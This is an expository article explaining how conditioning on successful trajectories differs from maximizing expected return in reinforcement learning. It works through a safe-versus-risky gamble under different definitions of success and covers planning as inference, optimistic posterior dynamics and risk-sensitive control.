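# Why conditioning on success differs from maximizing expected return

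## Policies, returns and what it means to condition on success

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent makes a series of decisions, each affecting the situation it faces next. The usual aim is to find the way of acting that earns the most reward on average. Another common method is to collect records of past behaviour, pick out the ones that ended well, and imitate the actions taken in them. When outcomes depend on chance, the two methods can favour different actions, even though it might seem that actions that earn more would appear more often among the successes.

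### The parts of a decision problem

A commuter drives to work every morning. A *state* is whatever she needs to know about her situation to choose what to do and predict what comes next, such as where she is and what time it is. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as joining the motorway or staying on the back roads. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of moving to each next state, given the present state and the action. For example, the motorway may be clear four days in five and jammed on the rest, and she can't control which. Her *policy*, written π, is her rule for choosing actions. It can be a fixed habit or a set of probabilities, such as taking the motorway 70% of the time and the back roads 30%. One morning's drive is an *episode*, and its sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. Each step has a numerical *reward*, perhaps one point per minute saved,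 and the *return* is the total reward along the trajectory.

The same parts apply to a doctor who chooses a treatment based on a patient's features, or to a chatbot in a conversation whose length depends on its own choices and the user's replies. Both examples come from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field.

A trajectory τ has a probability, and it pays to write it out. In the form that Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses, with s for states and a for actions, it is

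p(τ) = p(s1) × π(a1 | s1) × p(s2 | s1, a1) × π(a2 | s2) × p(s3 | s2, a2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". After the starting state, the factors alternate between π factors, which the agent can change, and p factors, which are the dynamics and which she cannot change. Much of the difference between conditioning and maximizing comes from which of these factors a calculation holds fixed.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards when the agent follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by their probabilities under π. Q depends on what the agent does after the action as well as on the action itself. The commuter's Q for the motorway is her average result on motorway mornings given how she drives the rest of the route, including any exit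 she habitually misses.

(Many textbooks also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Levine points out that one can get the same effect by changing the dynamics, so that every step carries a fixed chance of ending the episode.)

### Two questions about the same problem

Someone who maximizes wants to know which policy has the highest expected return under the true dynamics:

π* = the policy π for which E[return | π] is largest

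E stands for the average over all trajectories, including bad ones, each weighted by its probability. Murphy treats maximizing this average as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle.

Someone who conditions on success begins with a policy that already exists. This is the *behaviour policy*, written π0: the policy that produced the data, or, where there are no data, the assumption one makes about how the agent acts before learning anything about success. Some of its trajectories succeed and some fail. The question is which actions are probable in a given state, given that things went well afterwards:

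π+(a | s) = P(a | s, success), with trajectories drawn from π0

This distribution is the *success-conditioned policy*, and the notation follows Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*.

Maximizing expected return means searching for the best of all available policies, including ones nobody has tried. Conditioning on success describes a population of past trajectories. It gives a probability for each action, and those probabilities become a policy only when someone decides to act on them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes "prediction", which means estimating the expected return of a fixed policy, from "control", which means finding the best one. Conditioning on success needs only prediction, because it concerns only how π0 performs.

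An action that π0 never takes cannot appear among the successes, however good it is. Brun and Sun (2026) note in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that such actions keep probability zero no matter how many times one repeats the procedure.

### Bayes' rule and a small gamble

Bayes' rule converts the chance of success given an action into the chance of the action given success:

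P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The *prior* is the probability of an action before conditioning on success, P(a | s), which here is π0. The *posterior* is its probability after conditioning on success. Conditioning multiplies an action's probability by the ratio of its success rate to the average success rate in that state, so the probability rises exactly when the action's success rate is above that average.

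If the only reward is a 1 for success or a 0 for failure at the end of the episode, an expected return and a success probability are the same number. The rule then becomes

π+(a | s) = π0(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

with Q and V both computed for π0. Russo works with this setting, and Brun and Sun derive the same formula. They also apply it where rewards arrive at every step, possibly with discounting, but they warn that the result is then no longer a literal conditional probability.

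In the gamble, the agent makes one choice and the episode ends. The safe action always gives a return of 0.6. The risky action gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected return is 0.5. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time, so its expected return is 0.55. The safe action maximizes expected return, however often the behaviour policy takes each action.

Conditioning on success requires an event that either happens or doesn't, and a return of 0.6 is neither a success nor a failure. Russo solves this by rescaling the return to lie between 0 and 1, then drawing a yes-or-no label that comes up "success" with probability equal to the rescaled return. We will call this a *faithful success label*. An action's success rate then equals its expected rescaled return, so a policy that maximizes one also maximizes the other.

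In a thousand episodes split evenly between the two actions, the safe action succeeds about 300 times and the risky action about 250. Given success, the posterior probability is therefore 300/550 = 6/11, or about 0.545, for the safe action and 5/11, or about 0.455, for the risky one. An agent that chooses actions with these probabilities earns about 0.555 on average, which closes only about a tenth of the gap between the 0.55 earned by the even split and the 0.6 earned by maximizing expected return.

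A standard yardstick for how far a distribution has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = the sum over all x of q(x) × log( q(x) / p(x) )

The divergence of q from p is the average, over outcomes drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome is under q than under p. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. With the half-and-half prior as p, the divergence in natural logarithms is about 0.004 when q is the posterior above, and log 2, about 0.69, when q is "always safe". The order of the arguments matters. With "always safe" as p and the half-and-half policy as q, the divergence is infinite, because q takes an action half the time that has zero probability under p.

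KL divergence connects the two questions because it can turn an inference problem into an optimization problem. Levine looks for a policy whose trajectories have the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that conditioning produces. In the other direction, Rawat describes a common way of training language models, which maximizes a learned reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the scaled reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as prior and the reward as evidence. So a control problem and a conditioning problem can have the same solution if they are set up to match.

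### What decides how far the answers differ

The match between conditioning on success and maximizing expected return depends on how one defines success, how one treats the dynamics, and what behaviour one assumes for later steps. The gamble illustrates the effect each choice can have.

Suppose we define success as a return above some bar instead of using a faithful label. With the bar at 0.5, the safe action always clears it and the risky action clears it half the time, so the posterior puts 2/3 of its weight on the safe action. The resulting policy earns about 0.567, more than with the faithful label. If we raise the bar to 0.7 and keep the same actions and payoffs, only the risky action can clear it. The posterior then puts all its weight on the risky action, and an agent that copies the successes earns 0.5, less than the 0.55 it started with. Russo finds this pattern in an example with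 a hundred actions. Moderately high bars beat the faithful label because they separate good actions from mediocre ones more sharply, but very high bars select actions that are merely volatile.

The treatment of the dynamics matters because conditioning on success selects lucky outcomes along with good actions. Under the faithful label, the risky action returned 1 in all 250 successful risky episodes, since an episode that returns 0 is never labeled a success. Estimating the odds from the successes alone would therefore suggest that the risky action always returns 1. These distorted odds are the *posterior dynamics*, the transition probabilities after conditioning on success. A planner who mistook them for the real ones would value the risky action at 1 and choose it over a sure 0.6, even though its expected return is only 0.5.

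Levine describes exact inference as assuming that the agent has some control over the dynamics as well as over its actions. His remedy is to hold the dynamics at their true values and let only the policy vary. Russo similarly distinguishes the states that successful trajectories visit from the states that an imitator of those trajectories will visit. These can differ because the imitator can copy the actions but not the chance outcomes that followed them. Neither problem arises when the dynamics are deterministic, because each action then has only one possible next state and conditioning cannot change the transition probabilities.

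Even with deterministic dynamics, conditioning on success can differ from maximizing expected return, because conditioning weights each action by how often the behaviour policy goes on to succeed after taking it. In a version of the gamble without chance, the risky action leads to a fork where the agent can see that one branch pays 1 and the other pays 0. The behaviour policy still picks a branch at random, so the risky action succeeds half the time in its records, and conditioning on the faithful label gives that action probability 5/11, as before. A maximizer always takes the risky action because it will then choose the branch that pays 1.

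Conditioning penalizes the risky action for a mistake that the new policy would not repeat, because every success that reached the fork took the good branch and the success-conditioned policy therefore takes it too. Brun and Sun study repeating the update, recomputing Q each time for the *current* policy. In the fork example, one repetition reverses the ranking. The risky action now has a Q of 1, against 0.6 for the alternative, and its probability rises from 5/11 to about 0.58. Where there are no data, the prior over later actions is a modelling assumption. Levine makes it uniform for simplicity and notes that one can express any other prior through the reward.

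### Where people use it

Success conditioning appears in at least three literatures, which make these choices differently. In planning as inference, the subject of Levine's tutorial, the analyst writes a probabilistic model of states and actions, adds artificial "optimality variables" that depend on the reward, and infers the actions given that all these variables came out favourably. This method requires a model but no past successes.

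Return-conditioned models learn from logged trajectories. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) describes training a model to predict the action from the state, the time step and the return, then giving it the desired return at run time. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which treats a trajectory as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. The requested return corresponds to the bar in the gamble, and the user can set it too high.

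Developers of language models use the simplest version. They sample many outputs, keep those that pass a test, such as having a correct final answer, and train the model further on them. Russo lists several methods descended from this idea, including STaR, which trains a model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning led to the right answer, and robots that practise alone while an automatic detector picks out the successful attempts. He also observes that each transition in text generation is deterministic, since the next state is the text so far plus the token the model chose. Success therefore cannot depend on lucky transitions unless something the model did not choose also affects the next state, as when a user replies or a robot's gripper slips.

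## When conditioning on success ranks actions correctly in a single decision

A single decision is the easiest case for conditioning on success because the agent has no later choices to make. It takes one action and receives a return that depends on that action and on chance. The state is fixed, so we omit it from the notation and write Q(a) for the expected return of action a and S(a) for its success rate, P(success | a).

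### What the posterior ranks

In this shorter notation, Bayes' rule reads

π+(a) = π0(a) × S(a) / P(success)

P(success) is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

π+(a) / π+(b) = [π0(a) / π0(b)] × [S(a) / S(b)]

The first bracket measures how often the behaviour policy took each action, and only the second measures how well each action did. Suppose the behaviour policy in the gamble example takes the risky action 90% of the time. Under a faithful label, the risky action then makes up 88% of the successes, although the safe action has the higher success rate. To rank the actions correctly, one has to divide by the prior. The ratio π+(a)/π0(a) is 1.18 for the safe action and 0.98 for the risky one, which is the right order.

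This ratio equals S(a) divided by a constant, so it ranks actions in the same order as their success rates. This order matches the ranking by expected return exactly when the success rate rises with expected return across the available actions, meaning that S(a) > S(b) for every pair with Q(a) > Q(b), and S(a) = S(b) for every pair with equal Q. Finding out which definitions of success meet this condition is harder than proving the result, which is almost trivial.

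### Definitions of success that keep the order

Conditioning on success ranks actions correctly in one case where each action fully determines its return. The return then equals the expected return, so any success probability that rises with the return gives the right order, whatever its shape. If success only requires a return above a threshold, conditioning may rank unequal actions equally, but it never reverses their order. For example, actions that always return 0.6 and 0.9 both exceed a threshold of 0.5 every time, so conditioning ranks them equally.

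If the return does depend on chance, a faithful label still works, because an action's success rate is then its rescaled expected return:

S(a) = (Q(a) − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

This is a straight line in Q(a), and the order survives whatever the odds are.

Other success labels fit the same scheme. Let u(y) be the probability that an episode with return y counts as a success. Then S(a) is the average of u(return) after action a, which decision theorists call an expected utility, with u as the utility function. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) makes this link through the "target-based approach" to risky choices, in which a decision maker wants the outcome to reach a random target. If the target is independent of the outcome, the probability of reaching it equals an expected utility, where the utility of an outcome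 is the probability that the target lies at or below it. *Utility-Probability Duality* credits Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) with proposing this approach.

So whoever defines success also chooses an attitude to risk, perhaps unintentionally. A fixed success threshold makes u a step function, which treats all returns below the threshold as worthless and all returns above it as equally good. A faithful label is equivalent to drawing a new threshold for each episode, uniformly between the lowest and highest possible returns. If returns are scaled from 0 to 1, a return of 0.6 clears such a threshold 60% of the time.

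Only a straight line is safe for every gamble. To see why, compare a sure return of p with a gamble that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Their expected returns are equal, so a label that ranks correctly has to give them equal success rates:

u(p) = p × u(1) + (1 − p) × u(0)

If this holds for every p between 0 and 1, u is a straight line. If it fails for some p, slightly changing the gamble's odds produces a pair of actions that the label ranks in the wrong order.

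A strictly increasing transformation of the reward can change which policy is optimal. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) show this in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, contrary to earlier work that had claimed certain transformations of this kind leave the optimal policy unchanged. They therefore allow only linear ones. The method they study refits a policy to its own past actions, weighting each by the return that followed, and its update has the same form as success conditioning with a faithful label. In the running gamble, if the success probability is the square of the return, the safe action succeeds 36% of the time and the risky action still succeeds 50% of the time, so the risky action ranks first.

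The effect of a transformation depends on whether it is applied before or after averaging over chance. Squaring the two success rates under the faithful label, which are already averages, gives 0.36 and 0.25, so the safe action stays ahead. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method called MaxRL that maximizes the logarithm of the success probability on each input. Because the logarithm is applied after this averaging, MaxRL favours the same policy as ordinary reinforcement learning on any single input. Across inputs, it differs by giving more weight to those on which success is rare.

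### The gamble under three definitions of success

The table starts from the even split between the two actions, which earns 0.55 on average.

| Definition of success | Success rate, safe | Success rate, risky | Posterior of the safe action | Average return of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 0.6 | 0.5 | 54.5% | 0.555 |
| Payoff of at least 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.567 |
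| Payoff of 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.500 |

The bar at 0.5 gives the best result here, but it ranks the actions correctly only because of these particular payoffs. If the risky action paid 1 with probability 0.7, it would be the better choice, with an expected return of 0.7 against 0.6 for the safe action. The faithful label would then rank the risky action first, but the bar at 0.5 would still rank the safe action first, because the safe action's success rate is 1 and the risky action's is 0.7.

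A bar set just below a steady payoff therefore favours steadiness too much, while one set just above it favours volatility. A doctor who counts only complete recoveries as successes will prefer an operation that cures half the patients and kills the rest to a drug that reliably restores most of a patient's health. In finance, *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) considers an investor with a fixed budget who wants the highest possible probability of reaching some level of wealth, and finds that the best plan is essentially all-or-nothing. This is because neither money beyond the target nor money that falls short of it adds to that probability.

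### Why a faithful label never lowers the average

Let returns lie between 0 and 1, so that S(a) = Q(a) under a faithful label, and write E for the average over actions drawn from π0. The behaviour policy earns E[Q]. The success-conditioned policy takes action a with probability π0(a) × Q(a) / E[Q], and each time it does, it earns Q(a) on average. Its expected return is therefore

sum over a of π0(a) × Q(a) × Q(a) / E[Q] = E[Q²] / E[Q]

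Subtracting the old average leaves

gain = (E[Q²] − E[Q]²) / E[Q] = Var(Q) / E[Q]

where Var(Q) is the variance of Q across the actions that the behaviour policy takes. A variance is never negative, so the expected return cannot fall, and it rises whenever two actions in use have different expected returns. In the gamble E[Q²] is 0.305, and 0.305/0.55 gives the 0.555 in the table.

Štrupl and colleagues prove the improvement by this variance argument. Dayan and Hinton had already proved a similar result in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997) for a related method, Hinton's 1989 relative payoff procedure. They showed conditions under which the procedure is guaranteed to increase the mean return, even when it changes its parameters a lot in one step.

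Dividing the gain by E[Q] again gives the relative gain, Var(Q)/E[Q]², which Russo calls the *action-influence*. It measures how much success rates vary, relative to their mean, across the actions the behaviour policy takes. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action or if all its actions have the same success rate.

The same algebra shows what an unfaithful label does. The new policy now weights actions by S and still earns Q, so its average is E[S × Q] / E[S], and

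gain = Cov(S, Q) / E[S]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when actions with above-average success rates tend to have above-average returns. The gain is about +0.017 for the bar at 0.5 and −0.05 for a payoff of 1. With many actions, a label can rank some pairs of actions in the wrong order and still raise the average return, because the covariance depends on all the actions.

Russo splits the effect of an unfaithful label into two factors. One is how much more sharply it separates the actions than the faithful label does, measured by the relative spread of the success rates. The other is the correlation between its success rates and the true expected returns. In the gamble, setting the bar at 0.5 separates the actions 3.67 times as sharply as the faithful label does, with a correlation of 1, so the gain is 3.67 times as large. Requiring a payoff of 1 separates them 11 times as sharply,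 but the correlation is −1, so the result is a loss 11 times the size of the faithful label's gain.

### A correct ranking can still leave a poor policy

Misranking comes from a badly defined success event. With a well-defined event, conditioning ranks actions correctly, but the prior still influences the resulting policy. Conditioning reweights the actions of the behaviour policy, so every action that sometimes succeeds keeps some of its probability.

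Russo gives an example with two arms, the usual name for the options in a one-shot choice of this kind. One succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. There is no doubt here about what counts as success. The posterior probabilities work out at 0.495 and 0.505, the same as the success rates, because the prior of one half cancels against the overall success rate of one half. The new policy succeeds with probability

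0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

Always choosing the better arm would give 0.505. One update gains 0.00005 of a possible 0.005, or 1% of the gap. The action-influence is 0.0001, so the relative gain is 0.01%.

The ranking is correct, and with enough data the better arm would be easy to find. The policy falls short of the maximum because it *samples* from the posterior. Dividing the same posterior by the prior and always choosing the action with the highest ratio would achieve the full 0.505. When the label is faithful, this extra step turns conditioning into maximizing, at least among the actions the behaviour policy tries.

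Sampling actions from the posterior has some merit when data are scarce. Separating success rates of 0.495 and 0.505 by two standard errors takes about 20,000 trials of each arm. With a few hundred trials, always choosing the apparent winner would often mean committing to the wrong arm. Sampling from the posterior barely changes the action probabilities in that case, so it risks little.

The improvement is much larger when the actions differ more. Xu, Tajaddodianfar and Allison (2024), in *Improving Reward-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Armed Bandits using Normalized Weight Functions*, simulated ten arms with mostly low success rates and collected 1,000 trials by choosing arms at random. Random choice earned 0.0816 per trial. Choosing each arm in proportion to its share of the successes earned 0.131, about 60% more. They also tested a sharper rule that subtracts each arm's share of the failures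 from its share of the successes, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. This earned 0.157.

The subtraction helps because an arm's share of the successes exceeds its share of the failures exactly when its success rate is above the average, so the rule drops every arm that looks below average. In the simulation it dropped five of the ten arms. The plain posterior would still occasionally choose any of those five that had ever succeeded. Xu and colleagues also compared reward-conditioned policies with standard methods for such problems, which estimate the value of each arm and try the uncertain ones. The plain conditioned policies learned more slowly and settled at lower rewards than the standard methods.

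The choice of scale affects how far even a faithful label moves the policy. Suppose the gamble's designer allows for returns between −1 and 1, although no action returns less than 0. The rescaled averages become 0.8 and 0.75, and the updated policy chooses the safe action with probability 51.6% instead of 54.5%. The order is the same, but the update is weaker because adding a constant to every return shrinks the relative differences. The constant would not change a maximizer's choice. Using the tightest possible range helps, but it requires knowing the lowest possible return, which Štrupl and colleagues mention as a possible drawback of linear transformations.

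These problems don't come from yes-or-no labels themselves. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) describes a method by Toussaint and colleagues that also turns normalized rewards into the probability of a yes-or-no variable. The method then searches for the policy that makes "yes" most probable. In the gamble, that policy is "always safe", because the method maximizes the probability of "yes" instead of conditioning on it.

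### Chance matters even in one step

Conditioning on success can fail even in a single decision, as the last row of the table shows. That example has no later state and an exact posterior, but conditioning on a payoff of 1 still puts all its weight on the worse action.

Conditioning on success can misrank actions in a single decision only if chance affects the return after the agent acts and the probability of the success label is not linear in the return. Without chance, a probability that increases with the return cannot reverse the order of two actions. With chance, an increasing linear probability still ranks actions by their expected return. In Levine's optimality variables, the probability of a "yes" is an exponential of the reward, which curves upwards much as the square does. They can therefore also favour a gamble in a single decision if the payoff is still uncertain when the agent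 acts.

With a faithful label, conditioning on success ranks the actions correctly but can still give the agent false beliefs about their outcomes. Even in a single decision, the agent can wrongly conclude from the successes that the risky action always returns 1. This does no harm as long as the agent chooses by how often each action succeeds and never uses the successes to estimate an action's return.

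## How exact inference over many steps becomes optimistic and risk-seeking

A faithful label depends on the whole return, so it can be assigned only when the episode ends. Planning as inference instead attaches a yes-or-no label to every step, so an algorithm can work through the episode one step at a time. The probabilities of these labels multiply while rewards add, so each label's probability has to be an exponential of that step's reward for the product to depend on the total reward. Because an exponential curves upwards, conditioning on success can favour a gamble over a sure thing with a higher expected return, as in a single decision. Over many steps, this can happen at every transition that depends on chance.

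### Optimality variables and the trajectory posterior

The standard statement of the model is Levine's tutorial. To the usual states, actions and dynamics it adds a yes-or-no optimality variable O at each step t, with

P(O_t = yes | s_t, a_t) = exp(λ × r(s_t, a_t))

Here r is the reward and λ is the reward scale. A larger λ makes the label more sensitive to differences in reward. The rewards must be zero or less because a probability cannot exceed 1. If they have an upper limit, one can meet this requirement by subtracting that limit from all of them. In episodes of a fixed length, this scales the weight of every trajectory by the same factor, which then cancels.

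With a uniform prior over actions, conditioning on a "yes" at every step gives

p(τ | all yes) ∝ [p(s1) × p(s2 | s1, a1) × p(s3 | s2, a2) × …] × exp(λ × return of τ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The bracket is the probability that the dynamics produce these states, given the actions. The last factor is the product of all the label probabilities.

Levine concedes that the exponential may look like an arbitrary choice, but it makes the product of probabilities over steps depend only on the total reward. The faithful label, whose probability equals the reward, lacks this property. Under that label, a trajectory with rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a weight of 0.25, and one with rewards of 1 and 0 would have a weight of zero, although both return 1.

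If the dynamics are deterministic, the bracketed term is the same for every possible trajectory, so the trajectory with the highest return is also the most probable. When the dynamics are stochastic, a trajectory can have a large weight because random transitions happened to lead to high reward.

### Backward messages and the log-expectation backup

An agent needs action probabilities at each state, and Levine computes them from *backward messages*. The message β(s, a) is the probability that every label from now on comes up "yes", given the state and the action. The message β(s) is the same probability given only the state. At the last step β(s, a) is just exp(λr). The earlier ones follow by working backwards:

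β(s, a) = exp(λ × r(s, a)) × sum over s' of p(s' | s, a) × β(s')

β(s) = sum over a of π0(a | s) × β(s, a)

The posterior probability of an action is then π0(a | s) × β(s, a) / β(s). This is the success-conditioned policy again, with the message as the success rate.

Levine takes logarithms of the messages and calls them Q(s, a) and V(s), because they do the work of action values and state values. In this section the letters have that meaning, so they no longer stand for expected returns. With λ = 1, the recursion becomes

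Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s')]

A formula of this kind, which computes the value of an action from the values of the states that may follow, is a *backup*. The ordinary one, the Bellman backup, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s')]

The log-expectation backup agrees with the ordinary expected-value backup when only one next state is possible. When the possible next states differ in value, the log-expectation backup is higher, because exponentiating before averaging gives extra weight to higher-value states. If rewards are scaled by λ, dividing the logarithms by λ keeps values in units of reward. The backup is then r + (1/λ) log E[exp(λV(s'))]. Rawat gives this form with a temperature in place of 1/λ.

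The gap between the two backups can be enormous. If an action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01, its expected return is −0.01, but the log-expectation backup with λ = 1 values it at 0.99. Even if the loss were a million, the value would still be 0.99, because the exponential of a large negative return is already practically zero. A 1% chance of disaster can lower the value by at most log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Levine warns that policies of this kind can have disastrous results in practice.

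### The odds after conditioning

Applying Bayes' rule to the next state, instead of the action, gives the posterior dynamics:

p(s' | s, a, all yes) = p(s' | s, a) × β(s') / [sum over x of p(x | s, a) × β(x)]

The label at the current step depends only on s and a, so its probability is the same for every next state and cancels. Conditioned on success, the probability of each next state is therefore its true transition probability times the chance of succeeding from it, renormalized. A next state with twice the average chance of success becomes twice as probable.

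*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls this effect *optimistic inference*. The effect also occurs in approximate inference. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers agents that are unsure of the dynamics and finds that the inferred dynamics are biased towards high-value successors unless the analyst constrains them to match the agent's own predictions.

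### The gamble in two steps

To run the gamble through this machinery, let the agent choose at the first step and receive the payoff at the second. The safe action leads to a state worth 0.6. The risky action leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The messages for the two actions are

β(safe) = exp(0.6λ)

β(risky) = ½ exp(λ) + ½

The safe action is worth 0.6 in every row below, and the true chance of winning is 0.5. At λ = 1, the safe and risky actions have weights of 1.822 and 1.859, so the risky action gets a probability of 50.5%. At λ = 5, the weights are 20.1 and 74.7, and the risky action gets 78.8%.

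| Reward scale λ | Value of the risky action | Probability of choosing it | Posterior chance of winning | True average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 49.5% | 0.622 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 50.5% | 0.731 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.863 | 78.8% | 0.993 | 0.521 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 96.5% | 0.99995 | 0.504 |

In a deterministic problem, raising λ brings the policy closer to the one with the highest return. Here, raising λ moves the policy further from it, and in the limit the agent always gambles. Lowering λ doesn't help much, because although the value of the risky action approaches its true mean of 0.5, the labels become so insensitive to reward that the policy falls back to the prior. λ sets both how decisively the agent chooses and how strongly it favors risk. No value of λ raises the probability of the safe action above about 50.5%.

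If the risky action were less likely to win, its message would still overtake the safe action's, but at a higher λ. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning, this would happen once λ passed about 11.5.

The errors also build up over an episode. Suppose the agent takes the risky action in ten such gambles in a row, at λ = 5. The posterior probability that it wins all ten is 0.993 to the tenth power, or about 0.935, while the true probability is 1 in 1,024. Or suppose it has to choose once between ten safe payoffs and ten risky ones. The expected return is 6 for the safe course and 5 for the risky one, but the ratio of the messages is 3.72 to the tenth power, so the posterior favours the risky course by about 500,000 to 1.

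### Chance treated as if it were choice

The recursion averages over next states with weights p(s' | s, a) and over actions with weights π0(a | s). These averages differ only in their weights, so the calculation does not distinguish the agent's choices from the environment's transitions.

With a uniform prior over the branches, the two-branch fork described earlier has the same message as the coin toss, ½ exp(λ) + ½. At λ = 5, conditioning gives the good branch a probability of 0.993 in both cases. This is sound at the fork, because the agent can see which branch gives a reward of 1 and can take it 99.3% of the time. But the agent can't control the coin, so it will still get the good branch only half the time after the toss.

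As Levine points out, the control over the dynamics that exact inference assumes carries a penalty for departing from the true ones. An identity in Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, makes this precise:

(1/λ) log E[exp(λV)] = the largest value, over all distributions q, of E_q[V] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the true distribution of next states and E_q is the average under q. The left side is the log-expectation backup without the immediate reward. The right side is what an agent could earn if it were free to pick its own odds and paid for the change in KL divergence. The best q is the posterior dynamics. At λ = 5 the agent in the gamble would move its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.993, pay 0.131 for this, and come out with 0.863, the value in the table. Holding the dynamics fixed takes this freedom away.

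### Optimism and risk-seeking are different things

Optimism concerns beliefs, while risk-seeking concerns choices. Someone who thinks the coin will come up heads 99.3% of the time is optimistic, even if she never bets on it. A gambler who knows the coin is fair but still prefers the toss to a sure 0.6 is risk-seeking without being optimistic. Optimism can lead to risk-seeking, since anyone who believed she had a 99.3% chance of winning would sensibly take the bet.

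The faithful label produces only optimism, since its posterior still ranks the safe action first. Exponential labels produce both optimism and risk-seeking, and the identity above shows why the two are hard to distinguish. An agent with accurate odds and a taste for risk values the toss at 0.863. An agent that believes it can change the odds, with a penalty for doing so, assigns the same value and makes the same choice. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly links a family of optimistic value functions to risk-seeking measures of return, including the exponential one, but there the optimism is about which actions agents will take.

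The difference matters when someone uses the posterior as a forecast. A planner who treated the posterior dynamics as real would value the toss at 0.993, a larger overestimate than the 0.863 that exact inference assigns. Someone setting money aside for losses over ten gambles would reserve far too little if they relied on the posterior's 93.5% chance of no losses, however the gambles were chosen.

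### Exponential utility in control theory

Control theorists knew the log-expectation formula long before anyone derived it from optimality variables. If R is the return, the quantity

(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

is the *certainty equivalent* of a gamble under exponential utility, meaning the sure return that the agent would accept in its place. Howard and Matheson brought it into sequential decision problems in 1972. Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, credit Jacobson with introducing it for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, and Whittle later extended that theory to controllers that observe the state imperfectly. The field's name for it is *risk-sensitive control*.

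Expanding the exponential as a power series, averaging and taking the logarithm gives

(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)] = mean of R + (λ/2) × variance of R + terms in λ² and higher powers

For small λ, the agent adds a bonus of about λ/2 per unit of variance. In the gamble, the risky action has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the first two terms add up to 0.5 + λ/8. Under this approximation, the risky action overtakes the safe one at λ = 0.8, close to the exact value of about 0.82. At λ = 5, the approximation gives 1.125, which is more than the action's maximum possible return, so it is useful only for small λ.

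In risk-sensitive control λ can also be negative. Variance then counts as a cost and the agent avoids risk, which often suits an engineer better. Optimality variables rule this out, because a negative λ would make high-reward steps *less* likely to count as optimal. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, recover the cautious side by changing how the method measures the distance between the policy's trajectories and the posterior. They replace KL divergence with a family of divergences whose parameter sets the attitude to risk. (They work with costs instead of rewards, so there a negative parameter means risk-seeking.)

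### Why the posterior is not the best risk-seeking policy

Conditioning does not quite solve a risk-seeking control problem. A risk-seeking controller with λ = 5 would take the risky action every time and get a certainty equivalent of 0.863. The posterior policy takes it 78.8% of the time and gets 0.829, so it is suboptimal even by the exponential standard.

The shortfall comes from the action side of the recursion, where β(s) averages over actions using the prior instead of taking the maximum, as a controller would. This can change the ranking of earlier actions as well as the sharpness of the choice. Suppose the agent can pick the coin toss or a fork with four branches, of which one pays 1 and three pay 0. The agent can see what each branch pays, so the fork is worth a certain 1 if it chooses well, whatever its attitude to risk. With a uniform prior over the branches, the fork's message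 at λ = 5 is (148.4 + 3)/4, or 37.9, against 74.7 for the toss. The posterior therefore gives the coin toss a probability of about two thirds.

Ito and Kashima characterized what the posterior optimizes in problems with chance, which had been unclear. They add the logarithm of the policy's own action probabilities to the cost and solve the risk-sensitive problem. Each value of the risk parameter above −1 has a unique best policy, which converges to the exact posterior as the parameter falls towards −1. At −1 itself, the added term cancels the policy out of the objective, so all policies that give every action some probability score the same, and the posterior is singled out only as the limit. Ito and Kashima call the posterior risk-seeking in this sense, but note that its recursion differs from that of conventional risk-seeking control.

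Repeating the procedure brings the two closer by removing the influence of the prior, but the agent remains risk-seeking. Watson and colleagues describe *posterior policy iteration*, in which each posterior over actions becomes the next prior while the dynamics stay fixed. In the gamble at λ = 5, every round multiplies the odds of choosing the risky action by 3.72, so the agent ends up always gambling.

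Inference does not have to be risk-seeking. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) puts a posterior over policies instead of trajectories. In a one-step problem with random rewards, this gives the same action probabilities as ordinary control with a bonus for randomness. Optimality variables give different probabilities because they exponentiate each possible reward before averaging over chance.

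### Optimism as a way of exploring

Optimism can help an agent explore. An agent that doesn't know its environment has to try options whose value is unclear, and it will try them if it assumes the best about them. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) methods are built on this idea. They rate each option near the top of the range in which its average plausibly lies, which favors options with few trials because their ranges are wider. Ito and Kashima likewise list help with exploration among the merits of risk-seeking policies.

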